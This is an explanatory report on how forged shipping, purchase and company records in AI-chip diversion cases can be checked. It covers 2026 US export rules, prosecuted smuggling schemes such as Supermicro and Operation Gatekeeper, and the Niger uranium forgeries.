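# Fabricated procurement trails alleging diversion of AI chips: how forged shipping, purchase and company records can be checked

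## What a chip purchase leaves on paper, and how the papers can mislead

A procurement trail is the linked set of records that a purchase leaves, from order and payment to shipment and delivery. Such trails have become evidence in disputes over AI accelerators (AI chips), the processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the declared one, in breach of the rules. Investigators who suspect it look at the records early, because the chips are easy to move and are kept in private buildings.

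A smuggler may forge the papers to hide where chips went (forgery to conceal). Someone may also forge them to allege a diversion that did not happen, or to blame the wrong party for a real one (forgery to accuse). To tell the two apart, a checker first needs to know what an honest sale looks like on paper and what the law allowed on the day the goods moved.

### The route of one order

A company might order 64 servers with eight H100s each, 512 chips in all, for its data centre in Malaysia. In a typical chain, Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells finished machines to a distributor, which sells them to the company.

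Each of these sales begins with a purchase order, the buyer's written request for stated goods at a stated price, so one set of servers generates at least three purchase orders. The seller confirms the order and later issues a commercial invoice, which is a demand for payment. A seller can write an invoice without anyone's agreement. Sellers also send pro forma invoices, which look much the same but set out terms for a sale still under discussion. An investigator who mistakes one for a commercial invoice will count a sale that may never have closed.

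The server maker installs the chips in server chassis at its factory and records their serial numbers. The chip maker has its own list of the serial numbers it shipped to that factory. Together, the two lists show that the chips were at the factory but provide little evidence of where they ended up.

The distributor may then ask the buyer for an end-user certificate, a signed statement naming who will use the goods and promising not to pass them on. If the sale needs an export licence, the exporter applies for one and sends the certificate to the licensing authority. Payment creates records at the buyer's and seller's banks, and often at a third bank between them.

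A freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others, collects the crates and works from the packing list, the seller's account of what each crate holds and weighs. For sea freight, the carrier issues a bill of lading, its receipt for the cargo, which names the shipper, recipient and goods. For air freight, the air waybill serves as the receipt. The carrier counts the crates and may weigh them, but it does not normally open them, so the description of the goods comes from the shipper. When a forwarder combines several customers' cargo, there are two receipts for the same crates. The forwarder gives its customer a house bill, which names the real seller and buyer. The carrier gives the forwarder a master bill, which may name only the forwarder's offices at each end, so the names on the two bills can differ without any wrongdoing.

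The carrier uses its bills to compile a shipping manifest, a list of everything aboard the ship or aircraft, and sends it to customs. The exporter or the forwarder files an export declaration with customs, listing the goods, their value and their destination. When the goods arrive, the importer or its broker files an import declaration with a different customs service. The data centre signs for the crates and enters the servers in its inventory. Months later, officials may carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the exported goods are at the location given in the papers.

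| Document | Who writes it | Who normally keeps a copy | What it establishes, if authentic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Buyer, seller | The buyer asked for the goods | Whether the seller agreed or shipped |
| Commercial invoice | Seller | Seller, buyer, both customs services | The seller demanded payment | Whether anyone paid, and whether the goods exist |
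| End-user certificate | Buyer | Buyer, seller, licensing authority if the sale needs a licence | A named person made a promise | Whether that person kept it |
| Export licence | Licensing authority | Authority, exporter | A government permitted a sale | Whether a sale followed |
| Packing list | Seller | Seller, forwarder, buyer | What the seller claims to have packed | What the crates contain |
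| Bill of lading or air waybill | Carrier or forwarder | Shipper, carrier, forwarder, recipient | The carrier accepted crates for a stated journey | The contents, and any onward journey |
| Shipping manifest | Carrier | Carrier, customs | The carrier listed the cargo on one voyage or flight | The contents, and any onward journey |
| Export declaration | Exporter or forwarder | Exporter, forwarder, customs of the exporting country | The exporter declared a value and a destination | Whether that destination was the last |
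| Import declaration | Importer or broker | Importer, broker, customs of the importing country | The importer declared an arrival | Whether the goods stayed |
| Delivery receipt | Haulier, with the recipient's signature | Data centre, haulier, often the seller | Someone signed for crates at an address | Who uses the servers now |

The words "if authentic" in that table matter because an authentic document can still contain false statements. A document is authentic if the person or firm named as its author produced it. A buyer who plans to resell the chips can sign an authentic end-user certificate promising not to, and a carrier can issue an authentic bill of lading that lists chips when the crates hold scrap. An expert who confirms the signature, letterhead and stamp has established who produced the document, but not whether its contents are true.

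The column of copies matters just as much to a checker. A forger controls the invoice that turns up in a leak or a dossier, but would find it much harder to plant matching records in an airline's archive, a bank's ledger and a customs database. Still, records that agree are not always independent. The forwarder takes the description of the goods from the packing list, the carrier takes it from the forwarder, and the manifest repeats the carrier's bill, so all four documents may repeat a single statement by the seller. The weight of the crates, the flight they left on and the payment are better corroboration, because someone other than the seller recorded them.

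### What US rules allow, and since when

Even a perfect paper trail proves a breach only if the sale was unlawful on the date it was made. That can be hard to establish because the rules changed more than once in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls.

BIS requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Macau or to any country in its Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, with Hong Kong counted as part of it. The requirement also covers companies elsewhere that are headquartered in one of those places, or whose ultimate parent is. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence even if the chips never leave Singapore. This was disputed until BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026. Trump administration officials disagreed over whether there had ever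 been a gap in the requirement, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which put the possible gap at 18 months. Records from that period may document a sale that the parties believed to be legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will refuse a licence to export most chips on the restricted list to these destinations. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception in January 2026. BIS now decides case by case on exports to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the B200. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it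 works on.

The exception requires paperwork that a checker can ask to see. The exporter must certify that US customers will suffer no delay and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. The applicant must list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China and Russia. The exception applies only to goods leaving the United States itself, so an H200 shipped to China from a warehouse in Singapore is still subject to the presumption of refusal. If an allegedly licensed sale has no laboratory report behind it, the trail is incomplete. The exporter should be able to supply the missing report, since the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in the same rule to a standing five-year retention period for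 records.

An export licence permits a shipment but doesn't prove that it took place. BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Two months later, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China. Anyone who estimated China's stock of chips by adding up licences would have greatly overestimated it, even though the documents were authentic.

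The largest change took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply if the receiving company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes a conditional 30-day grace period for goods already in transit. A shipment that reached Johor in early December without a licence might therefore be a violation, a reported sale to an American company's subsidiary, or a delivery that was already in transit when the rule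 took effect.

The same rule also covers remote access to chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in a D:5 country or Macau. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems run by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

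Before November, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It had held that position since 2009 and repeated it in 2014, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could lawfully run its models on restricted chips in a third country. BIS now makes some claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", so disputes over past deals may continue.

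More changes are likely. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has backed adding a group of chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Politico reporting cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), one of them would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Another, the Chip Security Act, would add a new kind of record to the trail. Within a year of its passage, exported chips would need a way to check whether anyone had diverted them, such as a location signal or periodic audits at the approved site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that audits at predictable times let the owner move chips beforehand. Rehman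 claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and it applies to any end-use check with advance notice. Neither bill was law in early December 2026.

All these rules bind sellers, shippers and data centres, and none limits what a state may own. A future agreement between states might do so by capping each party's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Suppose the cap is 100,000 and a state has declared 99,800. The 512 chips in the Malaysian order would put it over the limit if they were secretly its own, and a rival could offer the procurement trail as proof of a breach. The rival would need to show that the chips exist, that they arrived, and that the company which received them was acting for the state. This is more than a prosecutor needs to show in a smuggling trial, which is that a named person broke an export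 rule.

### Four explanations for the same trail

A paper trail that appears to show a forbidden purchase may be genuine and correctly read. In that case, the servers exist, they went where the papers indicate, and the law forbade the purchase.

A document may also be genuine but misread. An analyst may treat a licence as proof of delivery, apply the November rule to a March shipment, or overlook a buyer's American parent. Transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their destination, is common in both legitimate trade and smuggling, so a stop in Singapore is weak evidence of either. Checking the documents for tampering will not expose a misreading, because nobody tampered with them.

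Then there are the two kinds of forgery, and they can produce the same piece of paper. Consider an invented invoice:

> Invoice 4471, 3 March 2026. Seller: Ardent Rack Systems, Singapore. Goods: 64 servers, eight H100 each. Total: US$17,920,000. End user: Tanjung Lark Analytics, Johor, Malaysia.

Tanjung Lark is a shell company, meaning a registered company with little or no business of its own. Its only director used to work for a state laboratory in a country under US embargo, here called X. The line naming Tanjung Lark as end user is false, because the company has never run a server.

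In one possible history of this invoice, the servers were real and went on from Johor to the laboratory in X, which now has the chips. The smuggler forged the invoice to conceal this, putting Tanjung Lark on it because in March 2026 BIS did not yet require a licence for an ordinary sale to a Malaysian company, while a sale to X would have needed one.

The invoice could also be a forgery meant to accuse X. In that case, no servers ever left Singapore and X received none. Someone who wanted X to face sanctions wrote the invoice and chose Tanjung Lark because any competent investigator would look up its director and find the link to the laboratory.

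The false line is identical. Proving it false doesn't yet reveal anything about X, because the line could be false whether X is guilty or innocent. For the same reason, a government facing such an accusation does not clear itself by showing that the invoice is fake. The useful evidence is outside the invoice. Sixty-four servers of this type weigh more than eight tonnes, so a carrier should have a record of them. A manufacturer should have their serial numbers, and a bank should have a record of the payment of nearly $18 million. If all of these records are missing, the sale probably did not happen.

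Those checks work less well when the forger has altered the records of a real sale. Suppose the 64 servers existed and were diverted to another country, Y, and someone replaced only the pages that lead to the final recipient. The weight, the serial numbers and the payment would all agree, and X would still be innocent. The case against X would then depend on the records of the final transfer, which usually have the fewest independent copies.

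US prosecutors have described forgery to conceal diversion in a series of cases. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes false labels and swapped serial-number stickers among the allegations. There appears to be no public case in which an AI-chip trail was shown to have been fabricated to incriminate a state. That absence is hard to interpret, because the controls date only from October 2022, no treaty cap has yet given anyone a reason to fake a breach, and a successful forgery would be recorded as a genuine diversion. Without such cases, any estimate of how often these forgeries occur, or how well they would survive examination, has to rely on analogy with other fields where forged papers did accuse a state, such as the letters about uranium from Niger.

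## False paperwork in prosecuted chip-smuggling cases

Court filings in AI-chip smuggling cases are useful for checking documents because they often describe both a false record and the record that contradicted it. Most of these filings contain allegations that no court has tested. In the United States, an investigator can open a case with a criminal complaint, a sworn statement meant to show a judge probable cause for an arrest. An indictment comes from a grand jury, which applies the same low standard and normally hears only the prosecution. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, but only about the person who enters it.

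### Supermicro and the dummy servers

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the men deceived the company too.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as though for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.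 Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The central false statement was that Company-1 was the end user. Supermicro's internal approval depended on this claim, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced records and messages to support it. Much of the remaining paperwork would have been accurate, since the orders were real and Company-1 took delivery of the servers. The purchase orders would probably have matched the invoices and delivery receipts.

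As the purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff paused shipments and began audits, and Company-1 had to show that it had room for the machines. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Chang of helping to produce false lease agreements for data-centre space, managing the auditors' access and arranging for a "friendly" auditor. A lease is easier to check than an end-user certificate because the landlord has a copy and investigators can find out whether the building has enough power for the servers.

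EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 count. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. The recorded total may have been accurate even if the machines were replicas.

Some of the same replicas were then used in an end-use check by the US Commerce Department. On 18 December 2025, shortly before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking them. The two men removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, attached them to the replicas and their boxes, and repacked the replicas in Supermicro's packaging. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of answering questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

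The serial numbers offered little protection because an inspector would have read them from stickers. If the stickers were taken from the real servers, every number would have matched Supermicro's list. An inspector would have learned more by asking to switch on a few randomly chosen machines.

The evidence that the warehouse display was staged came from records that nobody had prepared for an inspector. Prosecutors cite camera footage and encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance team.

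Sun is the only defendant in the case to have pleaded guilty. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, uses the court docket to date the plea to 8 October 2026, while EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. Sun admitted four counts, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One of them, conspiracy to obstruct justice, was not among the three charges announced in March. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is due in September 2027.

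Sun's plea establishes that he joined a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove what Liaw did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that replaces the earlier one and adds a fourth man, Sam Shao. They accuse Shao of using companies as a front for orders on behalf of the data-centre company Megaspeed and customers in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao and Chang are fugitives.

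### Operation Gatekeeper and the brand that did not exist

Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, so the facts of their case are firmer. The case was part of a wider investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to misdescribe the goods and the recipients. The funding was easier to trace, since Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Hsu's sentencing was scheduled for February 2026.

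Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Both cases were still pending in December 2025. The complaint against Yuan, by BIS agent Tyler Fox, is the fullest public account of how investigators exposed false paperwork for chips.

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) describes a Houston company that, judging by its dates and purchases, appears to be Hao Global. It received at least $1.5 million directly from a Hong Kong logistics company and more from Chinese companies through front companies, so an investigator who checked only the last sender of each payment would have missed part of the link to China. Shipping records showed that some of the company's chips travelled on through Singapore and Malaysia.

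On 10 May 2025, agents learned of pallets waiting in a New Jersey warehouse. The customer's orders to the warehouse gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but omitted the usual description of their contents. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with printed ones bearing the name SANDKYAN. One of the workers said the change was for "export purposes". Online searches found no such brand or company. Other new labels described the goods as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and carried new serial numbers and barcodes.

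The agents then searched the US customs database of export declarations. A US exporter must file a declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for any goods that need a licence. The form has a field for the export control classification number, the code that places a product on the control list. From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company left that field blank in declarations for adapter groups, modules and boards. It marked the shipments as needing no licence and gave their final destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. Such a facility normally forwards goods to someone else, so listing it as the final destination was a reason to ask questions even if the cargo had been adapters.

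The same shipping company's papers included a bill of lading for three pallets of adapter groups, which named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. The matching invoice listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" sold by a company in Colorado. The declarations for the Canadian shipments named that Colorado company as the US exporter. When agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. They could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity for the company.

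The invoice, the bill of lading and the warehouse labels for the three-pallet shipment all described adapters, but the same people could have supplied that description for all three. The goods themselves contradicted it, as did scraps that the workers had failed to clear away. In discarded packaging, agents found two bills of lading showing that a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia chips had shipped goods to the warehouse. On one pallet they found an invoice for 100 H200s that listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination.

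### A purchase history written after the seizure

BIS detained about $30 million worth of equipment. The people waiting for it thought the undercover agent had stolen it, and they agreed to pay $1 million for its return. One of them asked the agent for a fictitious invoice so that the American company sending the money would have a reason for the payment. A checker comparing that invoice with the bank record would have seen matching amounts and could have confirmed the payment, but would have had little evidence of its real purpose.

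In June 2025, after BIS had sent a detention notice, the group began to work out a purchase history for goods the government already held. According to Fox, a document titled "Equipment Procurement Framework" set out several versions. In one, a Singapore company bought the equipment from a US supplier and sold it to a second Colorado company, which leased it to Yuan's firm. Another version added a sublease to one more American company. Group chat messages proposed end-user entries that would show all the equipment staying in the United States.

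A second document listed what could go wrong. It described the Colorado company as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny by BIS. Naming the Singapore company as the seller might lead BIS to that company's records in SWIFT, the system banks use to exchange payment messages. The three companies had no correspondence about the supposed sales, and someone would have to fill in contracts, purchase orders and invoices once the group had chosen a route. Nobody could explain 100 H200 cards and 29 motherboards among the detained goods.

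Yuan also said in a voice message that if Yuan's company became the customer, the dates on some of the documents would be wrong and the authorities would have doubts.

This is the closest any public AI-chip case comes to fabricating a whole procurement trail, although the aim was to conceal diversion. If Fox's account is right, the people drafting it worried less about how any one document looked than about records they did not control and correspondence that had never existed. A checker can ask for both, because buyers and sellers of $30 million worth of equipment normally exchange weeks of messages about price, delivery and faults, and their banks have records of the payments.

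Another batch, of 85 A100s, was exposed by the timing of its movements. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip that also needs a licence for export to China. An employee of Yuan's company who was cooperating with investigators told them that the chips were in the company's Virginia office. A lorry collected the chips on 2 June 2025, and agents found them the next day in a New Jersey warehouse that handled only imports. The labels now described them as "contactor controllers", and the packing slip named a company in Germany. An alleged conspirator had registered that company at the German consulate in China, using a Chinese passport. The packing list also had the same Colorado address as the shipments to Canada.

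By 6 June, after the agents' visit, the chips had a new forwarder and new papers. They were booked on a flight to Taipei and described on the packing list as "PCIE Modules", and a Singapore company had signed the end-user certificates. Four days later, BIS opened all 26 boxes and found the 85 chips, worth about $663,000. Either the German or the Taiwanese papers might have passed on their own. Anyone who held both sets would have seen the buyer and description of the same boxes change within days, so a checker should ask forwarders for superseded and cancelled documents as well as final ones.

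### Buyers who did not pay, trade or answer

In August 2025, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting AI chips to China without a licence through ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX had received no payment from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting, but had received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

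A parent company or lender may have an innocent reason to pay a recipient's bill, but it would be more unusual if none of the named recipients had paid for any of 21 shipments. The complaint also concerns a $28.4 million invoice to a customer in Singapore whom US officials could not find. A search of the defendants' phones found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia. When the Department of Justice described the case, it was at the complaint stage and neither defendant had entered a plea.

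EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case that appears to be this one, the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States because shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not then require a licence.

In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that a property firm called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of AI chips bound for China. They found that it had never completed a property deal. A real estate company that had expanded into computing would have customers, premises with a large power supply, or staff who could run the machines. The lack of property deals suggests that Janford was a shell company, but does not by itself identify who was behind it or where the chips went.

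In the Thailand case, the false record was a certificate with a genuine signature. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China or to other countries subject to heightened export requirements. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matches the server model to a product made by Supermicro, which is not charged in the case.

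The seller became suspicious in January 2024, when English emailed before a compliance review and asked it to copy in two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer on the list. The following month, the chip maker tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. The sale fell through, as did a second order, for 500 servers, that English placed in April 2024 in the name of another Thai company.

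A failed verification is weak evidence on its own, because a new company may be hard to reach. The text messages are stronger evidence. When Kelly passed on a request for details about English's company, its customers and its revenue, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." Prosecutors charged all three men in March 2026.

The Thailand orders also show how authentic papers could support a false accusation. English had paid more than $20 million towards the first order, but the purchase was never completed. Someone who obtained the order, the certificate and the bank record, all authentic, could still make a persuasive case that 600 servers had reached China through Thailand. Only the seller's shipping records, or the lack of them, would show whether the servers had shipped.

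### Newer charges in California and cases in Asia

On 1 October 2026, US agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. A three-count indictment accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official describes the buyer as "the Chinese government".

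That allegation goes further than most in these cases, where prosecutors usually refer only to customers in China. It also matters more to a dispute between states than the amount of money does. An official's statement on the day of an arrest is an accusation, and a jury could convict Lui of smuggling without deciding whether the government was the customer.

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. Counting all 130 as Chinese computing capacity would overstate the alleged diversion by about three-quarters. Purchase records can cover all 130 servers even if only some were diverted, so each server needs its own evidence of arrival.

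Singapore has treated similar conduct as fraud. In February 2025, it charged three men with misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. Because the offence is lying to the supplier, prosecutors can prove their case without tracing each server to its final address, and a conviction would not establish how many chips any country had gained.

### Which records gave the schemes away

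In the cases with the most public detail, investigators compared the papers with goods, payments and private messages rather than depending on a suspicious signature or stamp. In New Jersey they also had an undercover agent and a cooperating employee. Outsiders who receive a leaked dossier can search for a brand name, visit an address or look up a company's registration, but they cannot open the crates or demand the bank records.

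These cases are also a poor guide to how well the checks work in general, because they include only schemes that the authorities caught. A smuggler who used a real data centre as cover, or kept incriminating remarks out of group chats, might never be indicted. Most of the cases come from the United States, where prosecutors could obtain customs data and search phones. Some of the allegations may also fail in court. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions and reports several outcomes, including a ruling that excluded key evidence.

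The forgeries in these cases were all meant to conceal smuggling, so they are a limited guide to forgeries meant to accuse a state of it. A smuggler labels H200s as adapters so that nobody notices them, whereas someone forging a trail to accuse a state has to make the chips visible. A blank classification code is therefore a good reason to open a crate, but it is little help in judging an invoice that openly lists H200s. The published filings also make common signs of smuggling, such as a shell company at a co-working address, easy to imitate.

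The table lists the main contradictions. Hsu and Hao Global have admitted falsifying papers, and Sun has admitted conspiracy. The other entries are allegations.

| Case | False record | What contradicted it | Who held the contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | End-user records naming Company-1 | Messages about delivery addresses in China | The participants |
| Supermicro | Serial-number stickers on dummy servers | Video of Sun and a broker moving the stickers | The operator of the surveillance cameras |
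| Hao Global | Shipping papers that misdescribed goods and recipients | More than $50 million in transfers from China | Banks |
| Operation Gatekeeper | SANDKYAN labels and declarations of "adapters" | Nvidia chips in the boxes, and a retailer's bills of lading in the rubbish | The warehouse |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Declarations giving a Toronto freight facility as the final destination | A bill of lading naming a Hong Kong recipient for similar goods | The New York shipping company |
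| Operation Gatekeeper | Declarations naming a Colorado company as exporter | No sign of the company at its address | The co-working space |
| Operation Gatekeeper, 85 chips | A packing slip for a buyer in Germany | Later papers sending the same boxes to Taipei | The new freight forwarder |
| ALX Solutions | Export papers naming recipients in Singapore and Malaysia | Payments from Hong Kong and China, and none from those recipients | ALX and its banks |
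| Janford Realtor | Purchases in the name of a property firm | No completed property deals | Land registries, in principle |
| Thailand orders | A signed certificate that the servers were not for China | The seller's emails and the chip maker's failed verification | The server seller and the chip maker |

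## Earlier accusations against states that rested on forged or disputed papers

The best-documented example of forgery used to accuse a state, rather than to conceal smuggling as in the chip cases, is a file of letters about uranium from Niger. The letters contributed to the American case for invading Iraq in March 2003.

### The Niger letters

The file concerned yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate that needs much further processing before use in a weapon. A UN resolution barred Iraq from buying it. In the central letter, dated 27 July 2000, Niger's president supposedly wrote to Iraq's president about an agreement, signed three weeks earlier, to supply 500 tonnes. Diplomatic notes, telexes and internal government messages accompanied the letter, according to FBI records collected in *The Niger Uranium Forgeries* by IRmep, a Washington research institute critical of how the FBI handled the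 case.

The FBI concluded that someone had pasted invented text onto genuine Niger government stationery. In the Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die*, Alain Chouet, a former French intelligence official, recalled that thieves had earlier taken stationery and a government seal from Niger's embassy in Rome.

The story also included a real trip to Niger, made in February 1999 by Wissam al-Zahawi, Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. IRmep says he went to ask for help in lifting the UN embargo. US agencies already had reports about the trip, and the text of the supposed agreement matched them, which reassured several analysts. But the match confirmed only that al-Zahawi had planned to go to Niger, and a forger could have known that too.

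Rocco Martino, a former Italian policeman and spy who sold information to governments and journalists, tried to sell the file around Europe. Martino has said it came from a woman at the embassy who worked with Italian intelligence, and that it seemed genuine. Italian authorities deny forging or spreading it. Early in 2002, Martino offered it to French intelligence for $100,000. Chouet says French technicians immediately recognised the papers as forged and returned them.

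By then Washington had received reports of what the papers contained, but not the papers themselves. On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign intelligence service that Niger planned to ship several tonnes of uranium to Iraq. A second report, in February 2002, contained what the service called the verbatim text of the agreement. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency found the extra detail impressive. The same service provided a third report in March. The CIA withdrew all three in April 2003 after concluding that they were based on the forged papers.

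One US intelligence official described the effect to the Los Angeles Times as the same bad information "coming in different doors", and France may have been one of the routes. In November 2002 a French foreign ministry official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. The following March, according to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal* (2003), US diplomats learned that this belief rested on the same papers and that the French now seemed "embarrassed". Anyone who had treated France as a second source would have counted the forgery twice. The French ministry's position is hard to reconcile with Chouet's recollection, but perhaps the intelligence service never told the ministry what it knew.

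The papers themselves reached US officials on 9 October 2002, when Elisabetta Burba, a reporter for the Italian magazine *Panorama*, took copies to the US embassy in Rome and asked for help checking them. She had received them from Martino, who wanted about €15,000. Six days later the embassy faxed them to Washington, where an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau soon became suspicious. The file included a plan for Iraq, Iran and others to wage a joint military campaign against the major powers, coordinated by Niger's embassy in Rome. The analyst thought this absurd and noticed that the plan had the same odd stamp as the uranium agreement.

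The bureau offered copies to other agencies at a meeting on 16 October. None of the four CIA representatives there remembered taking one, but investigators later found a set in a CIA vault.

On 19 December the State Department publicly named Niger as the alleged seller for the first time, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body inspecting Iraq's nuclear sites, had been asking London and Washington for evidence. Jacques Baute, the scientist who led its Iraq team, asked the United States again on 6 January 2003. The papers arrived on 4 February, a week after President George W. Bush had told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi efforts to obtain uranium from Africa. The State Department had held them for nearly four months. American officials attached a warning that they could not confirm the reports and had questions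 about some of the claims.

### What the IAEA found

Several days after receiving the papers, Baute searched Google for a detail in a letter from Niger's president and found a newspaper article that contradicted it. He told the Los Angeles Times that he then stopped asking how to catch the Iraqis and started asking whether the documents were real. In 2023 Louis Charbonneau, who had covered the inspections for Reuters, recalled in BusinessLIVE that exposing the forgery took a few searches and a matter of hours.

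| In the papers | What contradicted it |
|---|---|
| Niger's president, writing in 2000, relied on the constitution of 1965 | A newspaper article about Niger's change of constitution in 1999 |
| A foreign minister signed a letter in October 2000 | The minister had left office more than a decade earlier |
| The same letter was on the stationery of a military government | That government had ruled in the 1980s |
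| A meeting took place on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000" | 7 July 2000 was a Friday |
| The president's signature | Genuine signatures, beside which the IAEA called this one "childlike" |
| The agreement relied on a particular legal provision | The provision was out of date |

The minister had been out of office for 11 years according to Walsh, in *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*, or 14 years according to Scoop's *CIA Warned White House Last Oct That Iraq/Uranium Claims Based On Forged*. In either case, he could not have signed as minister.

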